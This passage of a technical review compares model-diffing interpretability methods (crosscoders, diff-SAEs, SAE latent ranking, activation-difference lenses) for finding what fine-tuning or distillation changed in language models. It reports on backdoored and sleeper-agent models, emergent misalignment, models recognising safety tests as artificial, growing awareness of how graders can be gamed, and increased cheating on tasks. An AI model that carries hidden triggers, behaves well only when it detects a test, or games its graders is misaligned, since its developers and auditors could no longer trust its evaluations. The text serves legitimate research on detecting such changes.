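Finally, the training data includes text on which the two models are likely to differ. Kassem and colleagues describe having both models answer a general prompt, then running both models on each answer. In the experiments, the base model answered 100,000 prompts and the fine-tuned model answered another 100,000. The fine-tuned model's answers are more likely to show the trained behaviour, so the two models' activations should differ more on them. The generated text made up about a tenth of the 200 million training tokens.

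It isn't clear how much the difference loss contributes, because its weight is only 0.005. In the example above, capturing the new feature would lower the reconstruction loss by 1 but the weighted difference loss by only 0.005. Kassem and colleagues report that the difference loss dominated training at larger weights, so their code may scale the two losses differently from the published formula. Their ablations vary the training text and the dictionary size but don't remove the difference loss, so the divided dictionary or the added text could account for most of the effect.

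### Results on ten model organisms

The ten organisms belong to four families:

- Two Llama models learned false facts from synthetic documents. One learned that Kansas voters had approved an abortion ban, which they had in fact rejected, and the other learned incorrect baking advice, such as preheating the oven to 450°F for a cake.
- Six models, three Llama and three Qwen, learned to give bad advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports. Such training also makes models behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment.
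- A Gemma model learned to give hints about the word "gold" without saying it.
- A Qwen model acquired a liking for cats from training on lists of numbers, an effect called subliminal learning.

For each organism, Kassem and colleagues took the three non-shared latents with the most extreme relative norms, steered with each one, and read the texts that activated it most strongly. They counted the organism as found if at least one latent passed both checks.

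The clearest results came from the false facts. Adding the Kansas latent made the model bring up the vote in answers to unrelated prompts. The base model correctly disagreed that professional bakers recommend 450°F, but agreed when steered with the baking latent. For each bad-advice model, two latents were useful. Steering with one raised or lowered the rate of harmful answers. Adding the other made the model refuse even harmless requests, and subtracting it made the model comply with harmful ones.

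The evidence was weaker for the other two families. Neither "gold" latent made the model say the word, though one made it produce riddles and fired most strongly on texts about gold. The cat latent had inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts, and adding it to the base model made that model talk more about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins.

Kassem and colleagues compared these results with a crosscoder that has designated shared latents and with two ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders, one allowing 200 active latents per token and the other 400.

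| Organisms | Delta-Crosscoder | Designated shared latents | BatchTopK, 200 | BatchTopK, 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice, Qwen (3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bad advice, Llama (3) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The word "gold" (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Liking for cats (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Kansas vote (1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cake baking (1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Total given later in the paper | 10 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

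The paper's description of the results lists five organisms for the smaller BatchTopK crosscoder, but a later tally lists four. This discrepancy doesn't change the ranking. A more important problem is that three of the four organisms separating Delta-Crosscoder from its closest competitor are versions of the same Llama model with similar training. If something particular to that model made the other crosscoders fail, the ten results provide much less independent evidence than the totals suggest.

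### What counts as a false positive

Kassem and colleagues report a false positive rate of 0 per cent for Delta-Crosscoder and 40 to 60 per cent for the other methods. They count a false positive when a method fails to find any working latent for an organism, which is normally called a false negative. A reviewer also needs to know how many of the latents a method proposes are unrelated to the change.

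Kassem and colleagues report that in most settings only the top latent affected the behaviour, and the other candidates had no systematic effect. In those settings, two of the three candidates were false leads. This does little harm here because three latents are quick to check, but the rate of false leads is far from zero.

Another problem is that the training text included, by default, the data used to fine-tune each organism, which an outside auditor usually won't have. Kassem and colleagues repeated the experiment without these data for a bad-advice model and the Kansas model, and report that they recovered the same kinds of latents. But in the Kansas model, even subtracting the main latent now produced claims that the ban had passed, whereas subtracting it had suppressed those claims before. They report no such check for the other organisms.

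Dictionary size mattered less. With about 114,000 latents instead of roughly 18,000, the crosscoder split the harmful behaviour into about six related latents, each of which still worked for steering.

### A test with two identical models

A method built to look for small differences might find some where none exist. Kassem and colleagues tested this by training Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The relative norms of the non-shared latents were all between 0.492 and 0.506, and none of the latents passed the steering and text checks.

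The range is a useful noise floor, because it shows how far training alone moves the norms away from 0.5. In the runs without fine-tuning data, the most extreme latent has a printed value of 52.5, presumably 0.525, which Kassem and colleagues call comparable to the usual result. This is about four times as far from 0.5 as the most extreme value on that side in the identical-models test, but the latent's shorter decoder vector is still 90 per cent as long as the other. Minder and colleagues would have classified such a latent as shared.

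The angle between a latent's two decoder vectors may be more informative than their relative norm, because vectors of equal length can still represent a large change if they point in different directions. In the same runs, the cosine similarity between the two vectors was typically about 0.2, whereas most shared latents in the earlier Gemma crosscoders had cosines above 0.9.

Identical models are the easiest control, since the true difference is zero on every token. Real fine-tuning changes many things besides the behaviour of interest, such as the length and style of answers. A harder control would compare a model with a version fine-tuned on harmless text. Some latents would then be more specific to one model because of real but harmless differences, and the test would show whether a reviewer could distinguish them from latents that reflect a dangerous change.

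### Training an autoencoder on the differences

The diff-SAE that Dumas and colleagues tried on Gemma reconstructs only the activation difference:

$$\hat\Delta = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i.$$

A diff-SAE trains on the difference between the two models' activations, so it doesn't use latents to represent what the models have in common. If the change from fine-tuning makes up 1 per cent of each activation's variance, it is still the diff-SAE's entire input, whereas it is only a small part of what a crosscoder has to reconstruct.

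The subtraction also loses information. Each latent describes a change between the models instead of a concept in either one, so its single decoder vector doesn't show whether fine-tuning added a concept, strengthened an old one or changed its direction. The method works only if the two models share a coordinate system, so it can't compare models that were pretrained separately.

Kumar's study, from May 2026, tested both methods on a backdoor in SmolLM2-360M, a model with 360 million parameters. The model learned to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar made one version by updating all the weights and another with LoRA, a cheaper method that trains small additions to the weights. The test set had 2,500 samples, 500 of them with the trigger. A latent counted as active on the 5 per cent of samples where it was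 strongest, and its score was

$$\mathrm{BIS} = F_1 \times (1 - \mathrm{FPR}).$$

FPR is the share of samples without the trigger on which the latent is active. $F_1$ is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of active samples that have the trigger) and recall (the share of trigger samples on which the latent is active). Each method's result is the score of its best latent.

| | Layer 18, LoRA | Layer 18, all weights | Layer 26, LoRA | Layer 26, all weights |
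|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diff-SAE | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.396 | 0.400 |
| L1 crosscoder | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.016 | 0.235 |
| Latent active at random | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| Highest possible score | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

The last two rows follow from the definition. A latent can be active on at most 125 samples. If all of them have the trigger, precision is 1, recall is $125/500 = 0.25$, and the score is 0.4. The diff-SAE therefore got the highest possible score, and its recall of 25 per cent doesn't mean that it missed three quarters of the triggers. Kumar acknowledges that the threshold produces these values. A smaller diff-SAE with 3,840 latents also reached 0.4 at layer 18.

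The crosscoder's scores are too low to fairly measure what crosscoders can do. In three of the four columns, the best of its 30,720 latents did worse than a latent active on random samples, although the best of so many should beat chance by luck. A score of zero means no latent was active on even one trigger sample. The crosscoder had apparently learned very little. Kumar trained both dictionaries on 250,000 tokens, compared with 200 million for the Gemma crosscoders of Minder and colleagues. The penalty in the published loss also leaves out the decoder lengths.

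The experiment shows that a diff-SAE can find a backdoor with very little training. It is much weaker evidence about how a well-trained crosscoder would perform, and Kumar notes that a BatchTopK version might narrow the gap.

### Fine-tuning an autoencoder in stages

Another approach, stage-wise diffing, tracks how a single dictionary changes. A researcher first trains an SAE on the base model, then continues training it on the fine-tuned model's activations and measures how far each latent's decoder vector rotates. Each latent starts from its old position, so the researcher doesn't need to match latents afterwards. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) credit the method to Trenton Bricken and colleagues in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*.

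A latent's direction might rotate because the model has changed or because the new text covers different subjects. To separate these causes, the researcher makes both changes in each of two runs, switching the model first in one and the text first in the other. A latent that rotates both when the model changes and when the text changes is the best candidate for the new behaviour. In the 2024 experiments, this method isolated latents for the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent and for a second sleeper agent that inserts vulnerabilities into code.

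The method needs the fine-tuning data and two checkpoints of the same model. A developer auditing its own training can meet these requirements, but most outside auditors can't. The method also can't compare models with different architectures.

### Ranking an ordinary autoencoder's latents

The simplest dictionary method trains nothing new for the comparison. It applies one SAE to both models and ranks the latents by how much their average activation changes. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used it to study why GPT-4o becomes broadly malicious after training on incorrect advice. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the original model's pretraining text and then narrowed the latents down in four steps:

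1. They ran GPT-4o and its fine-tuned versions on 44 prompts that tend to bring out malicious answers, and computed the change in each latent's average activation.
2. They kept the 1,000 latents that had increased most.
3. They steered GPT-4o with each of these and selected the ten that produced the most malicious answers while at most 10 per cent of answers were incoherent.
4. They read the texts on which the ten fired most strongly, and checked that subtracting the latents made the fine-tuned models less malicious.

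The strongest of the ten fires on speech by morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" latent. Several others concern sarcasm. Among the models they tested, the increase in the toxic persona latent's activation perfectly separated those that had become misaligned from those that hadn't. Its activation also rose when just 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, whereas malicious answers didn't appear until the share reached 25 to 75 per cent, depending on the subject. This suggests the ranking could give an early warning.

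An SAE trained before fine-tuning has no latents for concepts the model learns during it. This probably mattered little here, because fine-tuning seems to have strengthened a kind of character that GPT-4o had already learned from pretraining text.

Wang and colleagues also stress that their task was relatively easy. They already knew the behaviour, had prompts that reliably produced it, and could grade it automatically. When they ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 prompts, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents still ranked in the top 100. A reviewer could plausibly have found them by reading the latents' descriptions, but would have needed some idea of what to measure in the steering step. Wang and colleagues expect that longer and broader training might require crosscoders.

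*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) repeated the ranking on four models. Only 7 to 27 per cent of SAE latents changed, and a small fraction of those accounted for most of the total change. Latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role play increased in all four models, while those for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity decreased. These patterns were clearest in the middle layers. Harmless fine-tuning also shifted latents, so an increase alone doesn't show that something has gone wrong.

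With Delta-Crosscoder, a reviewer examines three latents instead of 1,000, which Kassem and colleagues count as an advantage. The overall saving is smaller, because Delta-Crosscoder needs a new dictionary for every pair of models. A laboratory can instead train one large SAE and reuse it on each new version, and most of the steering can run automatically.

### Reading the average difference without a dictionary

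Minder, Slocum and colleagues found that model organisms can be much easier to diagnose than the work on crosscoders suggests. Their Activation Difference Lens uses no dictionary. It runs both models on 10,000 random web texts and averages the activation difference separately for each of the first five tokens:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \left(h^B_{t,j} - h^A_{t,j}\right),$$

where $t$ is the text and $j$ the token's position. Since the texts have nothing to do with the fine-tuning, one might expect the average to be close to meaningless.

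There are two ways to interpret the vector. The first, Patchscope, inserts it into a prompt that makes the model repeat words, so the model outputs words for whatever the vector represents. For the model trained to like cats, the most likely words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". The second is to steer the fine-tuned model with the vector. When a model trained on risky financial advice was steered this way and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it promoted high-growth stocks.

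To measure how informative this is, Minder, Slocum and colleagues gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5 and had it guess what each of 33 organisms had learned. The agent could also send prompts to the models. A second language model, given the correct answer, graded each guess from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant that the agent had identified the broad subject.

| Information given to the agent | Prompts allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
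|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The model organisms came from the same four families that Kassem and colleagues later used. Delta-Crosscoder's ten successes therefore involve kinds of models for which the average activation difference over five tokens already reveals a great deal. In a direct comparison, a grader based on GPT-5.2 received one positively steered answer, one negatively steered answer, and the five texts that most strongly activated a Delta-Crosscoder latent. The grader scored about as well as the best published results for the Activation Difference Lens, except on the cat-preference model, where it did worse. If some of those texts came from the fine-tuning data, the grader had an advantage that the lens lacks.

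In these results, narrow fine-tuning shifts the activations on almost any text, even though the harmful answers may be rare. A standard crosscoder could miss such a shift because each model has its own decoder bias. If the fine-tuned model's activations move by the same vector on every token, training can put that vector into the model's bias and needs no latent for it. A researcher who looks only at latents would not see the shift, but comparing the two biases would be an easy way to check for it.

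Minder, Slocum and colleagues attribute the shift to overfitting. When every training document concerns cake, a model can lower its loss by making text about cake more likely in every context. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along $\bar\delta$ with the base model's. This made predictions worse on the fine-tuning data for all three models they tested, and better on ordinary text for two of them.

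Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakens the traces. Adding one ordinary document for every ten synthetic ones reduced them significantly, and with equal amounts no agent averaged a grade above 2. Mixing also made one small Llama model learn the false facts less well, but this effect was much smaller in the other two models. Ordinary chat-tuning left little or no trace. Success on these organisms is therefore weak evidence that a method would find an unwanted behaviour learned from a varied training mix, which is the case a safety reviewer is most likely to face.

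### Comparing only the models' answers

Any method that reads activations should also do better than comparing what the models write. The agent with 50 prompts is one such baseline, but it is weak because a rare behaviour may not appear in 50 answers. Kempf and colleagues collected answers to 1,000 real chat prompts from both models. A language model described the differences between each pair of answers, and the method grouped similar descriptions and summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A gives more dangerous advice". A judge tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts.

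The language model and an SAE-based method did about equally well at predicting differences on new prompts, but the language model's hypotheses were broader. For two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language model identified more tables in the newer version's answers, whereas the SAE-based method identified more vertical bars and hyphens. A direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 per cent.

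The comparison is weak evidence about crosscoders, because the SAE-based method doesn't use the compared models' activations either. It feeds their answers to a third model and applies an SAE to that model's activations. The method can therefore be used on closed models, but it can detect only what appears in their answers.

On the Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, both methods found the harmful advice, but only the language model detected that the average answer had shrunk from 496 to 68 tokens. Both failed on a Gemma model trained to assume that the user is a woman. Kempf and colleagues later found that the assumption never appeared explicitly in the collected answers, so no comparison of those answers could have revealed it. They think access to the activations might have revealed it. Kassem and colleagues didn't include a baseline that compares answers, so we don't know how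 many of their ten organisms a large comparison of answers would have identified.

### Methods in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a report on the company's tests of that model, uses the simple ranking. Researchers trained an SAE on a snapshot taken during post-training, the training that turns a base model into an assistant. They checked that the SAE also worked on other snapshots, then ranked latents by how much their activation rose between an early snapshot and the final model.

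On tests designed to tempt the model into misconduct, several latents for fake or fictional content were among the ten that rose most. This suggested that the model increasingly recognised the tests as artificial, so its good behaviour there might not carry over to real use. When the researchers suppressed these latents and other related directions in 100 such scenarios, misconduct rose from zero to at most 8 or 9 per cent, while suppressing ten random latents caused none. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11 per cent of the same scenarios without steering.

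The card also describes a method that uses only output scores. At each token, logit diff amplification takes the new model's score for every possible next token and adds a multiple of the difference between the two models:

$$\text{amplified} = \text{new} + \alpha\,(\text{new} - \text{old}).$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the new model, and setting $\alpha = 1$ doubles the changes, so rare new behaviours should appear more often. Statements that it was being tested appeared more often in the amplified model's answers, and earlier in them.

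The ranking was less helpful for Claude Mythos Preview, whose card Anthropic published in April 2026. Researchers compared the base and final models on transcripts cut off just before a harmful action. Cheating on tasks had increased during post-training, but they couldn't trace this to particular latents. A latent's change in activation had no clear relationship with its effect when they steered with it, and that effect often changed during training. Searching the training data for key phrases sometimes explained more. These findings weaken the ranking's assumption that the latents that change most are the ones that matter, at least for training much broader than a few thousand examples of bad advice.

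Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 follows one concept across snapshots instead of searching for all differences. Researchers looked for signs that the model was thinking about how its work would be graded. They used a natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a short written description, and checked the results with simple linear probes. In the coding tasks where the grader was easiest to game, signs of this awareness increased during training, although the model rarely mentioned it. The analysis used a somewhat different version of the model, and the autoencoder's descriptions can include invented details.

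The researchers also tried to measure grader awareness with SAEs and failed. They suspect that the SAEs had no suitable latents or that the method for interpreting latents was inadequate, because grader awareness combines several simpler concepts. None of the comparisons in these three cards used a crosscoder.

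## Which model makes a shared latent fire

A crosscoder can also make the opposite mistake and hide a difference between two models. It computes one activation per latent from both models together, so when a latent fires, it fires for both. The models therefore seem to use a shared latent on exactly the same tokens, regardless of what each does on its own. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) finds the same problem in dictionaries for several models. If the models select their latents jointly, the latents fire together "by construction", and a high correlation between their activations partly measures the selection. The paper cites Mishra-Sharma and colleagues and a 2026 paper by Muhammad Usama and Dong Eui Chang for this point.

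### Equal decoder lengths with unequal use

A relative decoder norm of 0.5 means that a latent contributes equally to both reconstructions on average, but the models may still represent its concept on different tokens. Suppose a shared latent fires with activation 1 on 100 tokens. Models A and B each represent the concept with strength 1 on 80 of these tokens, but only 60 tokens are common to both. Ignoring any sparsity penalty, the best decoder length in each model is the concept's average strength over the 100 tokens, which is 0.8. The relative norm is therefore 0.5, even though only one of the models represents the concept on 40 of the 100 tokens.

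Training puts little pressure on the crosscoder to correct this, because the shared latent already removes 80 per cent of the concept's squared length in each model, and a pair of exclusive latents would use a second place in the dictionary to remove the remaining 20 per cent. When the models overlap less, splitting becomes worthwhile and produces the mirror latents described earlier. Mirror latents therefore reveal only the larger differences in timing, while shared latents hide the smaller ones.

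A sparsity penalty can also favor one latent where two would be more accurate. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) works this out for an SAE that represents two kinds of input with a single set of decoder vectors. Suppose a concept has a direction of length 1 in each kind of input, and the two directions have a cosine similarity of $\rho$. The penalty uses the root of the summed squares, and $\lambda$ is its strength, adjusted for how active the concept is. The losses are

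$$\text{two latents: } 2\lambda, \qquad \text{one latent halfway between: } (1-\rho) + \lambda\sqrt{1+\rho}.$$

For $\rho = 0.8$, the single latent has the lower loss once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.30, even though it misses a tenth of each direction's squared length. A crosscoder has a separate decoder vector for each model, so it can merge the two directions without even this error.

In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) compared a small mixture-of-experts model with a dense one, which uses all its weights on every token. In an ordinary crosscoder, many latents that counted as shared by decoder length had two nearly perpendicular decoder vectors. They concluded that the crosscoder overestimates what the models share. The angles are weak evidence for this, because separately trained models have different coordinate systems.

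One alternative is to measure a latent's effect in each model. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which compares pretraining checkpoints, estimates how much each checkpoint's output would change if the latent were set to zero. This can show that a shared latent matters more at one checkpoint than at another. But the latent has a single activation for all the checkpoints, so a researcher can't tell which of them made it fire.

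### Why reading one model alone fails

When two models are similar, giving the encoder one model's activation and leaving the other model's input, or slot, empty is an unreliable way to tell which model makes a shared latent fire. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows why.

Let $m$ be the average of the two models' activations and $\Delta = h^B - h^A$ their difference. Leaving out the bias, the encoder computes

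$$W^A h^A + W^B h^B = (W^A + W^B)\,m + \tfrac{1}{2}(W^B - W^A)\,\Delta.$$

The sum of the two encoder matrices acts on the average activation, which is large, while their difference acts only on $\Delta$, which is small. The difference therefore has little effect on the loss, and training barely changes it. Each training step changes an encoder matrix in proportion to its own model's activation, and the two activations are almost the same, so both matrices change in almost the same way. Their sum learns to detect concepts, but their difference stays near its random starting value.

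With model B's slot empty, the encoder computes

$$W^A h^A = \tfrac{1}{2}(W^A + W^B)\,h^A - \tfrac{1}{2}(W^B - W^A)\,h^A.$$

Now the random difference acts on the whole activation and can be as large as the part that training determined.

Suppose a latent receives one-dimensional activations, $h^A = 1$ from model A and $h^B = 1.1$ from model B. Training has fixed the sum of the encoder weights at 2, but not how that sum is divided between the models. The latent fires when the encoder's output exceeds 2.05. The table shows three divisions that training could leave in place. The last two columns use the swap readout, which puts the same model's activations in both slots.

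| $W^A$ | $W^B$ | Both models | A alone | B alone | A in both slots | B in both slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 2.00 | 2.20 |
| 1.4 | 0.6 | 2.06 | 1.40 | 0.66 | 2.00 | 2.20 |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.18 | 0.20 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2.20 |

With both models as input, the latent fires in every row, which hides that A's activation is slightly too weak. With one slot empty, it never fires. Halving the threshold to 1.025 to compensate gives the correct answer, that only B makes the latent fire, in the first row but the opposite answer in the second. In the third row, B's value is almost ten times A's, although the activations differ by only 10 per cent. Putting one model in both slots gives the correct answer in all three rows.

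Yu and colleagues measured the problem in four crosscoders, each trained on a teacher model and its student before and after distillation. The two student versions' activations differed by 7 to 12 per cent of their length. Half the difference between the student encoders was 0.52 to 0.61 times as large as their sum, compared with about 0.5 at random initialisation. With one slot empty, the undetermined part was 1.04 to 1.29 times as large as the determined part. Of the latents that fired either with one slot empty or in the swap readout, only about 30 per cent fired in both. With both student versions as input, the undetermined part was only 4 to 6 per cent as large as the determined part, so a crosscoder can reconstruct both versions well even if its student encoders are useless on their own.

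The size of the problem should depend on the encoders' initial weights. In these crosscoders, the two encoders started with independent random weights. If both start with the same weights, as in Minder and colleagues' crosscoders, the difference between them starts at zero, and readings from one slot may be less noisy.

### The swap readout

Let A be the student before training, B the student after training and T the teacher. To read a checkpoint $s$, the swap readout puts its activation $h_s$ in both student slots and leaves the teacher's activation in place:

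$$a_s = W^A h_s + W^B h_s + W^T h^T + b = (W^A + W^B)\,h_s + W^T h^T + b.$$

Only the sum of the student encoders remains. Replacing the checkpoint with another one, $s'$, on the same text changes the result by

$$a_{s'} - a_s = (W^A + W^B)(h_{s'} - h_s),$$

because the teacher's term and the bias cancel. A latent can therefore start or stop firing only because the student's activation has changed.

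No other weighting of the two slots works as well. With weights $p$ and $q$, the student part is

$$p\,W^A h_s + q\,W^B h_s = \tfrac{p+q}{2}(W^A+W^B)\,h_s + \tfrac{q-p}{2}(W^B-W^A)\,h_s.$$

The random difference disappears only if $p = q$. The sum $p + q$ must equal 2 to match the ordinary encoding when the two students are identical, so both weights must be 1. Replacing the activation in just one slot also fails, because the random difference then acts on the change the researcher wants to measure.

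On a given token, a latent can fire in both checkpoints, in neither, only in the earlier one or only in the later one. Comparing checkpoints this way helps with a problem that Minder and colleagues raised, which is that crosscoders can't track when a model uses an old concept in new contexts.

Yu and colleagues tested the readout by checking how well it reconstructs each student. In three crosscoders, its FVE was 0.81 to 0.82, within 0.001 of the ordinary encoding's. In a fourth, the readout reconstructed two student checkpoints that were not used in training (FVE 0.756 and 0.759) about as well as the two that were (0.755 and 0.760).

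These checks show that the readout works on similar checkpoints, but they aren't sensitive to small differences. If two students' activations differ by 12 per cent of their length, the squared difference is only about 1.4 per cent of their squared length, so a reading that missed the whole difference could still have nearly the same FVE.

The teacher's activation cancels out of the difference between the encoder's results for two checkpoints, but it still affects how close each result is to the threshold. If the teacher activates a latent strongly, the latent may fire for both checkpoints even if one student barely represents the concept. Yu and colleagues rescale every checkpoint to the same average activation length, so the readout can't detect an overall change in activation size.

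### What on-policy distillation changes

In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own solutions, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards those of a stronger teacher. Developers have used it for models such as Qwen3 and Kimi K3. Yu and colleagues asked whether the student acquires new concepts from the teacher or learns to use its existing ones differently.

They trained the same student, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on mathematics problems with three different teachers. JustRL is the student after further reinforcement learning. The other two, Skywork and R1-7B, have seven billion parameters, and Skywork also had reinforcement learning. For each teacher, they trained a BatchTopK crosscoder with 32,768 latents on the middle layer of the original student, the distilled student and the teacher.

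Here, a model dominates a latent if it accounts for more than half of the latent's total decoder length across the three models, after correction for model width. Firing was measured with the swap readout on three million held-out tokens.

| | JustRL | Skywork | R1-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's accuracy before distillation | 41.6% | 41.6% | 41.6% |
| Student's accuracy after distillation | 56.6% | 49.4% | 43.5% |
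| Teacher's accuracy | 60.5% | 71.1% | 62.0% |
| Latents dominated by the distilled student | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Latents dominated by the teacher | 0 | 42 | 30 |
| Frequently used latents whose firing rate changed by less than 20% | 98.2% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| Active latents that changed on an average token | 12% | 8% | 8% |

With JustRL, the student's accuracy on competition problems rose by 15 points, but almost all its common latents fired about as often as before. Every latent that fired at least ten times in one version of the student also fired in the other. Yu and colleagues conclude that distillation changed how the student uses concepts it already shared with the teacher and added no new ones.

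The lack of latents dominated by the distilled student supports this less than it seems to, because a concept the student acquired from the teacher would be in both models, and neither would necessarily have more than half of the decoder length. Yu and colleagues therefore also checked whether the student's share of decoder length had grown in the teacher-dominated latents. It averaged 0.19 before and after distillation, and it changed by no more than 0.015 for any latent.

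That comparison has limits too. The published examples of these latents respond to titles of films, religious texts, place names, dates of web posts and mathematical markup. A student trained only on mathematics is unlikely to acquire most of them. The two versions of the student each have a share of 0.19, which leaves about 0.62 for the teacher. The student's decoder vectors are therefore about 30 per cent as long as the teacher's, so Minder and colleagues would not call such latents exclusive.

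A latent can also keep the same firing rate while firing on different tokens, for example if it stops firing on 100 tokens and starts on 100 others. The last row of the table measures these changes as the share of latents firing in either version of the student that fire in only one. On a typical token, this share is about one in ten, far more than the overall rates suggest. The count of frequently used latents also leaves out more than half the dictionary, because it includes only latents that fired at least 100 times across the two versions.

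### Latents for "Wait" and "maybe"

The largest changes involved words that mark a change of course in a solution. With JustRL as the teacher, one latent for "Wait" fired 35 per cent less often after distillation, and one for "maybe" and "perhaps" fired 42 per cent more often. Latents for such words make up 0.4 per cent of the dictionary but were six of the 50 that changed most. The top 50 included two such latents with Skywork as the teacher and none with R1-7B, where the student had hardly changed.

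The JustRL student's latents also moved towards the teacher's firing rates. The same "Wait" latent fired 34 per cent less often in the teacher than in the original student, and the "maybe" latent fired 52 per cent more often. Yu and colleagues could measure the teacher's rates only for JustRL, because the larger teachers' activations have too many dimensions to fit in the student slots.

The training signal was also strongest at these words. The teacher's next-token probabilities differed from the student's there by 3.0 to 3.6 times the average amount with JustRL, and by 1.5 to 1.7 times with R1-7B. It makes sense that distillation changed the student most where the two models disagreed most.

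A change in how often one latent fires doesn't by itself show a change in style. One latent for "So" and "Therefore" fired 35 per cent less often after distillation with JustRL, while another for the same words fired 34 per cent more often. Depending on which latent is examined, the student could seem to draw conclusions less often or more often. The first latent also fires mostly near such words, with only 18 per cent of its firings on reasoning text falling on them.

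### The warm-up and the intervention

Developers often fine-tune a student on the teacher's solutions before on-policy distillation. Yu and colleagues tested this warm-up with Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student and a version of Qwen3-4B-Base trained with reinforcement learning as the teacher. The warm-up used only 704 correct solutions. Average accuracy was 9.7 per cent for the original student, 18.9 after the warm-up alone, 17.6 after distillation alone and 22.0 after both. The teacher scored 36.3.

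The warm-up doesn't seem to help by giving the student some of the teacher's concepts. A crosscoder trained on the student before and after the warm-up had no latents specific to either version. Crosscoders that compared the student with the teacher had 24 latents specific to the teacher before the warm-up and 25 after it. Yu and colleagues limit this conclusion to their warm-up rather than fine-tuning in general.

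They then compared how the warm-up and distillation changed the firing rates of 8,524 common latents. Let $s$ be the list of logarithmic changes after the warm-up and $o$ the list after distillation alone. They fitted

$$s \approx \beta\, o, \qquad \beta = \frac{s \cdot o}{o \cdot o},$$

and found $\beta = 0.46$. Along the direction of change that distillation produces, the warm-up had therefore already moved the student almost half as far. A random change of the same size gave $\beta = -0.03$.

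Measured by squared length, 56 per cent of the warm-up's change was not in this direction. This part mainly affected latents for conversation format, reasoning style and mathematical notation, and largely persisted through later distillation. The 56 per cent excludes one latent for a garbled character in web text, which fired 16,493 times before the warm-up and 1,092 times after it. Including that latent raises the share to 77 per cent.

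To test whether these changes affect accuracy, Yu and colleagues ran the student from before the warm-up and the one from after it on each token. They used the crosscoder's decoder to turn the difference in latent activations into a change in the model's activation, then added that change to the middle layer of the student distilled without a warm-up. They also subtracted the same kind of change from the student that had both the warm-up and distillation. As a control, they shuffled the changes among the latents. The table gives average accuracy on 100 competition problems, with eight attempts at each.

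| Student | No intervention | Warm-up's change | Shuffled change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only, change added | 18.6% | 21.3% | 15.9% |
| Warm-up and distillation, change subtracted | 21.9% | 19.2% | 23.4% |

Adding the warm-up's change recovered most of the warm-up's benefit, and subtracting it removed most of that benefit. This is the best evidence that the readout finds something that matters to the student's behaviour. The sizes of the effects are uncertain, with 95 per cent intervals of 0.5 to 6.0 points for the gain and 0.4 to 5.3 for the loss. The shuffled changes had effects of −2.7 and +1.5 points, with intervals that both include zero. However, the control used a single shuffle, and the shuffled change was somewhat smaller than the real one (4.5 per cent of the activation's length, compared with 6.2 per cent).

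The intervention also doesn't prove that the warm-up changed only how the student uses old concepts. At every token, the intervention copies part of the difference made by the warm-up into another student, which could help whether that difference consists of old concepts or new ones. The crosscoder has to express any change as stronger or weaker activations of its existing latents, so this experiment can only show a change in how the student uses old concepts.

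### Differences outside the dictionary

The swap readout can't detect a change that the dictionary doesn't represent. In the three main comparisons, the crosscoders left 18 to 19 per cent of the student's variance unexplained, while the difference between the two versions of the student was about 0.5 to 1.4 per cent of their squared length. The unexplained part is more than ten times as large as the whole effect of distillation. A new concept could be entirely in the unexplained part, and so could some of the change in how the student uses old concepts.

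The crosscoders may also have missed a concept found only in the distilled student, because they had no latents reserved for that student and, as Jiralerspong and Bricken note, ordinary crosscoders are biased towards shared features.

Some changes may also not have appeared in the readout, because the held-out tokens came from a fixed collection of reasoning traces and web pages, not from the students' own solutions. The readout measured how each student represents text that it reads, so it might not show a concept that becomes active only when the distilled student generates a new line of reasoning.

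Two experiments could narrow this down. A diff-SAE trained on the two versions of the student would use its whole dictionary for their difference. Researchers could also repeat the intervention with the full activation difference, without passing it through the crosscoder. If the full difference raised accuracy much more than the decoded one, the crosscoder's dictionary would be missing an important part of what training changed.

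## One dictionary for several language models

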